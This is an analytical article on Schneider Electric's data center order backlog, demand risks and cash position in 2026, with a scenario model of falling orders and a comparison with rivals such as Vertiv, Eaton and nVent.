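In the second quarter, Schneider Electric sold more Energy Management equipment in South Asia and International (€1,677 million) than in China and East Asia (€1,565 million). Sales in South Asia and International grew by 13.2% organically but only 9.1% as reported, partly because the Indian rupee weakened.

India had the broadest growth. Its Energy Management sales rose by a strong double-digit percentage, with all four customer groups contributing. Industrial Automation grew at a similar rate there, helped by distributors and products the company had adapted for the market. Australia's Energy Management sales also grew strongly, but the growth came mainly from data center projects and could be less steady.

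The Middle East grew by a mid-single-digit percentage in the second quarter despite the conflict there. In Energy Management, the Middle East and Africa together grew by only a low-single-digit percentage because Africa had completed large projects a year earlier. In South America, power grid projects supported growth while sales of catalogue products declined.

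## How firm is the demand for 2027 and 2028?

Schneider Electric's existing orders should keep its data center sales growing through most of 2027, even if new orders slow. They cover much less of 2028, and customers can still delay or cancel some of them.

Schneider Electric says data center demand at least doubled again in the third quarter of 2026 and its backlog reached another record. In a statement quoted by La Télé, Blum also said the new orders improved visibility for 2027 and 2028. That means the company knows more about what it will deliver in those years, but he gave no figure.

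### How large is the backlog?

Schneider Electric gave its backlog in euros for the end of 2024 and 2025. In July and October 2026, Blum said only that it was a record, so the last two rows of the table show minimums.

| Date | Backlog | Revenue over the previous 12 months | Months of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | €21,420 million | €38,153 million | 6.7 |
| End of 2025 | €25,362 million | €40,152 million | 7.6 |
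| End of June 2026 | More than €25,362 million | €42,042 million | More than 7.2 |
| End of September 2026 | More than €25,362 million | €43,781 million | More than 6.9 |

A record backlog is weaker evidence of firm demand than it sounds, because revenue has grown too. The backlog had to reach about €27.7 billion by the end of September to cover 7.6 months of revenue again.

The backlog was probably larger than that. Data center orders were roughly €13 billion in 2025 and accelerated sharply in the last quarter. If they were about €3 billion in each of the first three quarters, doubling that gives at least €6 billion in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Data center sales were around €3.5 billion a quarter, so the backlog would have grown by about €5 billion in six months. If nothing else changed, the total backlog was around €30 billion, or a little over eight months of revenue.

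#### How much of it is for data centers?

The company's February release divides the backlog by business rather than by end-market. Energy Management held €21,340 million of the backlog at the end of 2025, up 21% in a year, and Industrial Automation held €4,022 million, up 8%. Energy Management accounted for more than nine tenths of the increase. Data centers drove the largest rise, which was in North American Systems.

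Subtracting other customers' orders from Energy Management's backlog gives a rough estimate of how much belongs to data centers. Those other customers bought about €23 billion of equipment and services in 2025. Many of their purchases are catalogue products that ship quickly, so a backlog of four to six months of sales, or about €8 billion to €12 billion, seems reasonable. That would leave €10 billion to €14 billion for data centers, between two fifths and just over half of the company's total backlog. The share has probably risen since then.

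Schneider Electric linked data center orders to strong growth in the part of its backlog due in 2027 and beyond. According to RNA News' *Data centers remain standout industry for Schneider Electric*, Maxson, before she left in April 2026, expected orders to stay strong through the year as projects planned for the next 18 to 24 months took shape. Projects on that timetable would run to late 2027 or early 2028.

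### What can go wrong after a customer orders?

An order is a contract, but how firm it is depends on what the customer has to pay to get out of it.

In a hypothetical order for a €10 million prefabricated power room, the customer pays a 20% deposit. If the customer cancels before production starts, the supplier keeps some or all of the €2 million and has lost little. If the customer cancels when the room is nearly finished, the supplier may have spent €7 million on it. The supplier can reuse the circuit breakers, but another customer may not want a room with that layout. A sensible contract therefore makes cancellation more expensive as the work advances.

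Schneider Electric's published accounts show little about how well deposits protect it. The balance sheet in its *Half-Year Financial Report* (2026) has no separate line for them. The cash flow figures suggest that deposits weren't paying for the company's growth. In the first half of 2026, it had to put €1,208 million into trade working capital, which is mainly inventories and unpaid customer invoices, less what it owes suppliers. Large new deposits would normally have reduced that amount. But part of the increase arose because the company had sold €345 million of its invoices to financial firms for early payment at the end of 2025 and had stopped doing so by June.

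Cancellations do the least harm when they are rare and other customers are waiting for equipment, because the company can give the cancelled production slots to those customers. In a general slump, many buyers may want to cancel at once, and there may be no other customers to take their slots.

Shortages can also make demand look stronger than it is. A developer worried about getting switchgear in time might order from two suppliers and later cancel one order. Both suppliers would count the full order as demand, although the developer needs only one. Nothing Schneider Electric has published shows that this is happening, but it would be most likely when orders are growing rapidly and delivery times are long.

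#### Delays are more likely than cancellations

A developer that has bought land, secured power and signed a tenant has strong reasons to finish the site. Delays, which already happen where grid connections are slow, are more likely than cancellations.

Delays still cost money, because when sites open late, finished equipment can sit in a warehouse after Schneider Electric has paid for the metal and labor. That can add to the company's inventories, which rose from €5,368 million to €6,254 million in the first half of 2026. However, the company expected an increase, as it usually builds up stock in those months, and some extra stock protects it against missing parts.

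One missing component can delay a whole power module. In July, Schneider Electric warned that the conflict in the Middle East could put pressure on global supply chains in the second half of the year. Shortages usually only delay a sale, but the company can lose the sale if a competitor delivers sooner.

#### Some orders can lose money

A large, firm order can still lose money if the company agrees to a fixed price and copper then becomes more expensive or assembly takes longer than planned.

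Accounting rules require Schneider Electric to recognize the whole expected loss on a long-term contract as soon as it identifies one. At the end of June 2026, it had set aside €149 million for such losses, up from €132 million six months earlier. That is about 0.6% of the backlog at the end of 2025. But the company added €45 million to this provision in the first half of 2026, compared with €16 million a year earlier. These amounts are too small to suggest a serious problem, and the company doesn't link them to data centers in its accounts. They still matter because it is taking on more integrated projects, and larger ones.

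### The contracts with Switch and Digital Realty

In November 2025, Schneider Electric announced two American agreements, with the data center operators Switch and Digital Realty. The Switch agreement was worth $1.9 billion. Data Center Frontier put the combined value of the two at $2.3 billion, which leaves about $0.4 billion for Digital Realty.

The Switch agreement covers prefabricated power modules and chillers, with a three-year service contract for the chillers. Switch called the service contract the largest for cooling that Schneider Electric had ever taken on. Switch has campuses in Las Vegas, Tahoe Reno, Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Austin.

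At the earlier estimate of up to $1.7 million per megawatt for nearly all the electrical equipment, $1.9 billion would equip about 1,100 megawatts. If the agreement covered all the equipment except the computers, the same amount would equip about 500 megawatts. Either way, the equipment would be enough for several large buildings, and Switch will probably take delivery over a few years.

The term "supply capacity agreement" suggests that Switch reserved a share of Schneider Electric's future production. That would give Switch a place in the queue and let Schneider Electric plan its factories and buy parts earlier. If Switch has to pay for capacity it doesn't use, the $1.9 billion is almost as firm as an ordinary order. Otherwise, it is closer to a forecast.

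How much the backlog shows about future demand also depends on how the company counted the $1.9 billion Switch agreement, worth about €1.65 billion at $1.15 to the euro. If the company booked the full amount in 2025, Switch alone accounted for about two fifths of that year's €3.9 billion increase in the backlog. If it books each purchase only when Switch asks for the equipment, much of the $1.9 billion may still be outside the backlog, and future demand would be stronger than the backlog alone suggests.

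Switch and Digital Realty earn their money from tenants. A site is much more likely to go ahead if a tenant has signed a long lease, and easier to postpone if it is being built in the hope of finding tenants. An order from any colocation operator is therefore firmer when the site already has a signed tenant.

### Can the factories keep up?

Schneider Electric is increasing its capacity, but its total capital spending has barely changed. Net capital expenditure, which includes software and product development, was €669 million in the first half of 2026, €48 million less than a year earlier. It fell from 3.7% of revenue to 3.2%. Spending on buildings, machines and other physical assets fell from €519 million to €500 million.

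That looks low for a company whose data center orders have doubled. One reason is that Schneider Electric built some of the capacity earlier. In February 2026, the company said recent investment had allowed higher sales volumes in the United States, where its expansion plan of more than $700 million runs through 2027. Assembling prefabricated modules also takes less specialized machinery than making the breakers and power electronics inside them.

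Another reason is that partners are paying for some of the new capacity. Blum said on the July call, according to Stock Alarm's transcript, that the Foxconn agreement would also help protect the company from a possible "slowdown at one point of time in that industry". Schneider Electric has similar protection on the French factory it committed to build for SoftBank's data centers, because it will start only when SoftBank does.

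The company is cutting capacity elsewhere. In September it announced that it would close a factory with 145 employees in Vienne, in western France. It will also combine other sites in Eure, in Normandy, where it plans to invest €150 million. La Télé linked these changes to strong price pressure in mature markets such as housing.

Low capital spending will leave Schneider Electric with fewer idle factories if the boom ends, but it makes delivering on time harder if the boom continues. Orders of €6 billion a quarter would eventually require data center deliveries to rise by about 75% from their level in the third quarter of 2026. The company may manage that with Foxconn's help and better use of existing plants. If it can't, customers will wait longer or buy from someone else.

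### Where do the customers get their money?

The largest cloud companies pay for data centers partly with profits from their existing businesses and increasingly with borrowed money. In late November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that these companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

If all $300 billion went into building data centers, $15 billion to $45 billion would go to electrical and power equipment, based on Donen and Pfeiffer's estimate of a 5% to 15% share. The real amount will be lower, because companies also use bonds to buy chips and replace old debt. But Donen and Pfeiffer put Schneider Electric's entire data center revenue at $9.5 billion a year, so a change in how easily its customers can borrow could clearly affect that revenue.

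The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report also called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. It said share prices looked "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls, and depended on AI earning the profits investors expect.

In "circular" financing, some of the money returns to the company that provided it. For example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which uses the money to rent computers that contain the chip maker's products. The data center and the order for its switchgear are real, but the order depends on the chip maker's willingness to keep investing as well as on what the AI developer earns from its customers. If the chip maker's share price falls and it stops investing, the developer may need less space, and the data center operator may postpone its next building.

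Some customers would suffer more than others. Large, profitable cloud companies can pay for many of their projects even when borrowing becomes expensive, though they may choose to build fewer. Colocation operators usually need loans, and lenders look closely at their tenants. Young AI companies depend most on new money from investors. They matter more than they used to, since their demand was already accelerating in October 2025, according to Facilities Dive.

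The Bank's warning means that Schneider Electric's orders could fall suddenly, because many customers rely on the same bond and stock markets, but it doesn't show that the orders are weak. A supplier with 20 data center customers is less protected if all 20 would cut back for the same reason.

### How careful is "extremely careful"?

Fast addressed these risks on the October 2026 call, saying the company was "extremely careful to select those companies that will be there in the long term", as DiGangi reported.

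Careful selection should reduce the risk that a customer goes bankrupt with unpaid bills, but it does less to reduce the risk that a healthy customer changes its plans. Meta, for example, had plenty of money when it canceled several data center expansions in 2022. Schneider Electric could have lost those orders even after checking Meta's finances.

Selecting customers also gets harder as Schneider grows. If its data center orders double, it has to accept larger orders from existing customers, which increases its dependence on a few companies, or take on new customers, which are more likely to be young AI businesses without a long record.

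#### How much does one customer matter?

According to Schneider Electric's half-year report, no customer accounts for more than 10% of revenue. This is reassuring for the company as a whole, but its data center business could still depend heavily on one customer. Ten percent of 2025 revenue is about €4 billion, and data center revenue was about €10 billion, so a single customer could have made up as much as 40% of data center revenue without exceeding 10% of the total.

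Orders may also be more concentrated among a few customers than revenue is. A customer that placed a very large order in 2026 for delivery in 2028 would barely appear in 2026 revenue. Several colocation operators can also be building for the same cloud company. They would count as separate customers, but one decision by that company could delay all their projects.

#### What happens if a customer can't pay?

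Schneider Electric had €10,957 million in trade and other operating receivables at the end of June 2026, nearly as much as one quarter's revenue. The company says it takes out substantial credit insurance and uses other guarantees to limit its losses.

Credit insurance normally pays when a customer fails to pay for equipment it has received. It doesn't cover sales lost when a customer stops ordering. For a supplier like Schneider Electric, lost future orders are probably the larger risk, because its unpaid bills are spread over many customers in many industries.

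### What if data center orders halved for a year?

Sales would keep growing for about a year after the orders fell. This follows from a simple model, which rests on these assumptions:

- Data center orders were €3 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2025, €4.5 billion in each of the next two, and €6 billion in each remaining quarter of 2026.
- They fall to €3 billion a quarter throughout 2027 and return to €6 billion in 2028.
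- The company delivers each order in six equal quarterly parts, starting two quarters after the order.
- Nobody cancels or delays, and the factories can deliver everything on time.

These are estimates, not company figures. They imply data center sales of about €3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, consistent with the earlier estimates.

| Quarter | Orders | Sales | Change in sales over a year | Sales if orders had stayed at €6 billion |
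|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | €3 billion | €4.5 billion | +77% | €4.5 billion |
| April–June 2027 | €3 billion | €5.0 billion | +69% | €5.0 billion |
| July–September 2027 | €3 billion | €5.0 billion | +48% | €5.5 billion |
| October–December 2027 | €3 billion | €4.75 billion | +19% | €5.75 billion |
| January–March 2028 | €6 billion | €4.5 billion | 0% | €6.0 billion |
| April–June 2028 | €6 billion | €4.0 billion | −20% | €6.0 billion |
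| July–September 2028 | €6 billion | €4.0 billion | −20% | €6.0 billion |
| October–December 2028 | €6 billion | €4.0 billion | −16% | €6.0 billion |

The slowdown first affects sales in the third quarter of 2027, when they are still 48% higher than a year earlier. Sales don't fall below the previous year's level until the second quarter of 2028, after orders have recovered, so someone who watched only revenue would notice the problem more than a year late.

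In the same model, the orders in hand at the end of September 2026 cover about 70% of the data center sales expected in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but only about an eighth of those expected in 2028. So Blum's claim of better visibility is much stronger for 2027 than for 2028.

Total revenue would fall by a smaller percentage than data center revenue. If other sales stayed at about €8 billion a quarter, total revenue in the second quarter of 2028 would be about €12 billion, down 8% from a year earlier but still above the record of €11.46 billion. In the first half of 2026, each €100 of extra sales added €42 of profit. At that rate, losing €1 billion of sales would reduce profit in that quarter of 2028 by about €420 million. The fall in profit could be smaller, because large projects earn lower margins and the company could cut some costs.

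#### What would change the timing?

Some sales would fall sooner. If a fifth of data center orders were for catalogue products that ship in the same quarter, halving those orders would cut sales by about €0.6 billion in the first quarter of 2027.

A financial shock serious enough to halve new orders would probably also lead some customers to postpone deliveries of existing orders, which would reduce sales immediately. If they postponed a quarter of the deliveries due in the first quarter of 2027, data center sales would be €3.4 billion instead of €4.5 billion, erasing all the growth since the third quarter of 2026.

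Limited factory capacity would work in the opposite direction. Suppose the company could deliver only €4.5 billion of data center equipment a quarter. By early 2028 it would have a queue of late orders, and working through them would keep sales at €4.5 billion until the third quarter of that year. Sales would then dip to €4.25 billion for one quarter. A year of weak orders would barely reduce revenue, provided the waiting customers didn't leave.

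A longer slump would be worse. If orders stayed at €3 billion a quarter through 2028, quarterly sales would fall to €3 billion by the end of that year, slightly less than in the third quarter of 2026. Schneider Electric would lose the growth investors expect, but not its whole data center business, because customers ordered about €3 billion a quarter for most of 2025.

#### How well could the company cope?

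Schneider Electric had €4,518 million of cash at the end of June 2026 and €3,525 million of unused bank credit, against €5,524 million of debt due within a year. It also generated €4,635 million of free cash flow in 2025. A year of weaker data center orders therefore wouldn't threaten the company.

Buying PTC will leave Schneider Electric with less financial room to absorb a slowdown. The price is $22.6 billion, or about €20 billion, which makes this the largest acquisition in the company's history. If Schneider Electric borrowed all of that, its net debt would more than double from €15,360 million, and it could still be paying down the debt if data center sales slowed in 2028.

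#### Where would a slowdown show first?

Weaker demand would show up first in new orders, but their growth rate could be misleading. If data center orders stayed at €6 billion a quarter, year-over-year growth would drop from 100% in the third quarter of 2026 to 33% in the fourth, and to zero by the second quarter of 2027. Schneider would still be taking far more orders than it was delivering, though journalists might call the slowdown a collapse.

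If orders actually halved, they would be down by a third from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2027 and by half in the second. The euro value of the backlog would help distinguish this from steady orders, because it would keep rising if orders held steady and start to shrink if they halved. Schneider Electric published that figure in its last annual results, so it may do so again in February 2027.

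## How did Schneider Electric's rivals do in the same months?

The data center boom also helped Schneider Electric's American rivals, and Vertiv, the one most dependent on data centers, grew more than three times as fast as Schneider. Vertiv makes power and cooling equipment, mainly for data centers. Its net sales for July to September were $4,313 million, up 61% from a year earlier, and its organic orders more than doubled (Vertiv, 2026).

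Like Schneider, Eaton sells a broader range of electrical equipment, and it also sells aircraft parts. On 3 November it raised its 2026 target for organic growth after its third-quarter sales and earnings rose, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026). It had grown 14% organically in the previous quarter, more than it had forecast (Eaton, 2026).

| | Schneider Electric | Vertiv | Eaton |
|---|---|---|---|
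| Organic growth, July–September 2026 | 16.9% | 55% | 14% in April–June |
| Orders | Data center orders at least doubled | All orders more than doubled | Electrical Americas up 41% over the 12 months to June |
| Backlog | Record, roughly €30 billion (estimate) | Probably above $18 billion (estimate) | Electrical backlog up 18% in the year to September 2025 |
| Orders divided by revenue | About 1.2 (estimate) | At least 1.7 (estimate) | 1.1 for Electrical in the year to September 2025 |
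| Target for organic growth in 2026 | Raised from 10%–13% to 12%–14% | Raised from about 31% to 38% | Raised on 3 November |

Vertiv did not report its backlog or its ratio of orders to revenue in its latest results, so the estimates build on older figures. In the third quarter of 2025, the ratio was about 1.4 and sales were $2,676 million, so orders were about $3.7 billion. More than doubling that gives at least $7.5 billion a year later, or 1.7 times that quarter's sales. The backlog estimate also assumes that orders at least matched sales in the first half of 2026.

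### How good was Vertiv's quarter?

Vertiv's sales were about 15% higher than analysts expected, whereas Schneider's were 3% higher. That helps explain why Vertiv's shares rose more than 15% before the market opened, while Schneider's fell on the morning of its results. The figures for Vertiv come from 张, in *AI液冷龙头Vertiv Q3营收同比增长61%，订单增速超100%，盘前暴涨超15%*, which also breaks down the company's growth by region:

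| Vertiv's region | Organic growth | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 66.2% | 29.4% |
| Asia Pacific | 48.3% | 17.0% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 19.3% | 28.0% |

Vertiv's third quarter looks a little better than its underlying business because some equipment it had expected to deliver by June probably counted as third-quarter sales. Its second-quarter sales had grown by only 24.1%, slightly less than analysts expected, and its managers blamed this partly on the timing of projects. If sales in the second and third quarters of 2025 were about equal, Vertiv's sales over the six months grew by roughly 43% from a year earlier, including acquisitions.

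Vertiv forecast organic growth of 49% to 51% for the fourth quarter, while Schneider's annual target implied 4% to 11%. Vertiv also raised the midpoint of its full-year sales forecast by about $650 million, but most of that increase came from sales it had already made. Its third-quarter sales beat the midpoint of its own forecast by $563 million.

#### Have Vertiv's orders stopped growing?

Vertiv's orders in the third quarter of 2026 were more than double those of a year earlier, but they may have been no higher than at the end of 2025. Vertiv (2026) reported that organic orders in the last quarter of 2025 were up about 252% from a year earlier and 117% from the quarter before. That puts them at about $8.1 billion, compared with at least $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

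If Vertiv takes $7.5 billion of orders again in the fourth quarter, its orders would be down about 8% from a year earlier. Its backlog would still grow, because it expects to sell far less than that in the quarter. Schneider's order growth will also be measured against strong orders a year earlier.

#### Who pays in advance?

Vertiv's customers seem to be funding much of its growth by paying in advance. 张 pointed out that Vertiv's deferred revenue, which is mostly money received for goods and services it has yet to deliver, rose by about $2,313 million in the first nine months of 2026. That equals 87% of the cash its operations generated over the same period.

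Schneider, by contrast, had to put cash into its working capital in the first half. It has many more customers who buy ordinary electrical equipment and pay after delivery, so its data center contracts aren't necessarily weaker. But advance payments make Vertiv's orders more expensive to cancel, and Schneider's accounts don't show that it has as much protection.

### Why are the figures hard to compare?

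The companies measure order growth over different periods. Vertiv compares one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, while Eaton uses a twelve-month rolling average. Suppose a company's orders hold steady at $100 million a quarter, then double for two quarters. Vertiv's method would show 100% growth, but Eaton's would show 50% because the last twelve months would also include two ordinary quarters.

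Eaton's 41% is therefore stronger than it looks next to Vertiv's 100%. In the third quarter of 2025, Eaton reported only 7% growth on the same twelve-month measure for Electrical Americas. For the average to rise that much in nine months, orders in the most recent quarters probably grew by well over 41%.

The growth figures also cover different customers. Schneider's triple-digit growth is for data centers and networks alone, while Vertiv's figure covers all its orders. Eaton's 41% covers everything its Electrical Americas business sells, including equipment for homes and factories. For the third quarter of 2025, Eaton reported data center figures separately, with orders up 70% and sales up 40%.

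Organic growth is easier to compare across companies than reported growth, although details such as the treatment of high inflation can differ. Confusing the two measures would be a bigger mistake than overlooking those details. Hubbell, an American maker of electrical parts, increased sales in its Electrical Solutions business by 51% in the third quarter, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hubbell Q3 2026* (2026) put the organic part at just over 20%. Comparing the 51% with Schneider's organic growth of 16.9% would greatly overstate Hubbell's lead.

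Siemens's financial year ends in September, so its fourth quarter covers the same months as Schneider's third, and its annual targets cover a different twelve months from Schneider's.

### Did Schneider Electric gain market share?

Schneider Electric probably didn't gain ground on its rivals in the third quarter. Its data center growth looks like part of a general boom, and it seems to have lost some ground to Vertiv.

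Schneider's data center sales grew by an estimated 32% to 44%, if data centers were a quarter of its revenue a year earlier. Vertiv's organic growth was 55%. A year earlier, Vertiv's total sales were slightly smaller than Schneider's estimated data center sales, but by the third quarter of 2026 they were probably slightly larger.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric, data centers (estimate) | About €2.4 billion | €3.2 billion to €3.5 billion |
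| Vertiv, all sales, at $1.15 to the euro | €2.3 billion | €3.75 billion |

Vertiv's total includes some sales to other customers, and acquisitions contributed about six points of its 61% growth. Both would matter in ranking the two companies, but they don't explain most of the difference in their growth.

The difference nearly disappears over six months. If acquisitions also contributed six points in the second quarter, Vertiv's organic growth over the two quarters was about 37%, well within the range estimated for Schneider. I would therefore give more weight to the six-month figures than to the single quarter, and they suggest that the two companies kept roughly the same market shares.

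#### The regional comparison

Schneider probably did worse against Vertiv in North America than elsewhere. Data centers added roughly €500 million to €700 million to its sales there in the third quarter, if other customers again added about €100 million. If North America accounted for 50% to 65% of Schneider's data center sales a year earlier, its data center sales in the region grew 30% to 60%. That is less than Vertiv's 66.2% growth in the Americas, though late projects may have raised Vertiv's figure.

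Schneider's European data center sales fell in the second quarter. Weak demand or delayed projects are a better explanation than a loss of customers to competitors, because Vertiv also struggled in the region. Vertiv's organic sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell 3.3% over the first nine months, despite growth in the third quarter.

Eaton's growth doesn't suggest that Schneider lost share either. Schneider grew 16.5% organically in the second quarter, compared with 14% for Eaton, but this is weak evidence because the two companies have different mixes of customers.

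Comparing Schneider only with American companies can't show whether it gained or lost share in the whole market, because ABB, Siemens and Legrand sell much of the same equipment and are stronger than Vertiv in parts of the market, especially outside North America. Schneider could have kept pace with Vertiv while taking switchgear orders from ABB or Siemens, or losing busway orders to Legrand.

### Does a smaller data center share mean slower growth?

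Companies that make a larger share of their sales to data centers usually grow faster, as long as data center sales are growing faster than other sales. If data center sales grew by 40% at every company and other sales grew by 8%, a company that makes 25% of its sales to data centers would grow by 16%, while one that makes 80% would grow by about 34%.

Schneider's 16.9% growth is close to the first figure, and Vertiv's estimated 37% over six months is fairly close to the second. The difference in their customers could therefore explain most of the gap in growth, but it can't explain all of Vertiv's 55% growth in the third quarter.

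Within Hubbell, the business that sells to data centers also grew faster. Electrical Solutions, which includes those sales, grew by more than 20% organically, while Utility Solutions, which supplies power networks, grew by 9%. Hubbell's total sales rose by 24.6%, or about 12% without the 13 points from acquisitions. That was less than Schneider's growth, even though Hubbell's data center business was booming.

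nVent, which makes liquid cooling and enclosures for electrical equipment, falls between Schneider and Vertiv. It expected data center sales of more than $2 billion in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *nVent Electric (NVT) Q3 2026* (2026). At its third-quarter pace of $1.51 billion in total sales, that would be about a third of its revenue. Sales in its Systems Protection business rose by 53.4%, including any acquisitions.

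A company with a larger data center share would also lose more of its revenue in a slump. If data center sales fell by 20% and other sales held steady, a company with an 80% share would lose 16% of its revenue, while one with a 30% share would lose 6%.

Rapid growth has already made even a company as broad as Eaton harder to forecast. Morningstar analyst Nicholas Lieb raised his uncertainty rating for Eaton to "High" after its November results and called its growth "increasingly unpredictable" in Morningstar's *ETN*.

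### Where do the companies compete most directly?

Liquid cooling is probably where market shares can change fastest. Schneider leads in UPS and switchgear, but it entered direct liquid cooling by acquiring Motivair, as Eaton did by acquiring Boyd's thermal business. Eaton expected the Boyd business to have sales of $1.7 billion in 2026, including sales to aerospace and other industries. That is at least six times Motivair's estimated sales for 2025.

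Eaton's $9.5 billion price for Boyd was about 5.6 times Boyd's expected sales, a multiple similar to the one Schneider paid for Motivair. Eaton expected Boyd's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization to be 25% of sales, or about $425 million a year. The price was about 22 times those earnings, which will look cheap only if Boyd grows rapidly.

nVent is approaching Schneider from the other direction. On 1 October it completed its purchase of Maverick Power, which added power distribution to its cooling and enclosures. Eaton started with power and bought cooling, while nVent started with cooling and bought power. Both moves make Schneider's offer of power and cooling from one supplier less unusual.

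New products can also win sales quickly. nVent's chief executive, Beth Wozniak, credited them with about 30 points of the company's overall sales growth in the third quarter. That should worry established suppliers, because customers are evidently willing to buy equipment that is new to the market.

#### UPS and switchgear

Vertiv and Eaton are Schneider's main rivals in uninterruptible power supplies (UPS). Big customers often want equipment from more than one supplier, partly so that a shortage at one factory doesn't stop a whole project. Smaller suppliers can therefore win orders without being cheaper or better, if they can deliver on time.

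The equipment Schneider's rivals install now will affect their service sales for years. Vertiv's product sales grew by 63.6% organically in the third quarter, but its sales of services and spare parts grew by only 18.1%. New equipment needs less repair at first, and batteries usually last several years before they need replacing. If Vertiv is installing more UPS systems than Schneider, some of the benefit will come later, through service and battery sales.

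Schneider has more competitors in switchgear, but a better chance of defending its position. Its equipment already meets the electrical standards of many countries, and customers that use the same switchgear across several sites have a reason to keep ordering it. Those advantages help less when delivery times are long, because a customer with an empty building may accept equipment from an unfamiliar brand if it arrives three months earlier.

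### Are competitors pushing prices down?

There is little sign in the American results that suppliers were cutting prices hard to win orders. Vertiv's adjusted operating margin rose by 290 basis points from a year earlier, to 25.2%, and Hubbell's margin in Electrical Solutions rose by 400 basis points. Suppliers would find it hard to raise margins that much while cutting prices sharply.

Vertiv could have offered some discounts and still raised its margins. It credited the improvement to larger scale and more efficient manufacturing, which can cut the cost of each unit by more than a discount cuts its price. But with orders well above sales, it has little reason to offer large discounts.

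Vertiv's results also suggest that data center work can be very profitable, even though large projects may lower Schneider's gross margin. Vertiv's margin was higher than the 22.4% that Schneider's Energy Management business earned in the first half, although the two companies calculate profit slightly differently.

Prices look more vulnerable in Asia. Vertiv's margin there rose by 380 basis points to 17.0%, but was still far below its margin in the Americas. Schneider's prices in China were still falling at the end of 2025. Both facts are consistent with strong local competition, though Vertiv may also sell a less profitable mix of products in Asia.

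Huawei makes UPS and cooling equipment as well as AI chips, and Taiwan's Delta Electronics makes server power supplies, UPS and liquid cooling. Delta may be the more serious competitor outside China, because 800-volt designs depend on a kind of power conversion that Delta already does on a large scale. American restrictions and customers' security concerns make it much harder for Huawei than for Delta to sell in the United States.

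Foxconn, Schneider's Taiwanese partner for prefabricated modules, could become a competitor too. It assembles AI servers and knows many of Schneider's customers. If it learns to build the power modules well, it could eventually offer those customers servers and electrical equipment together.
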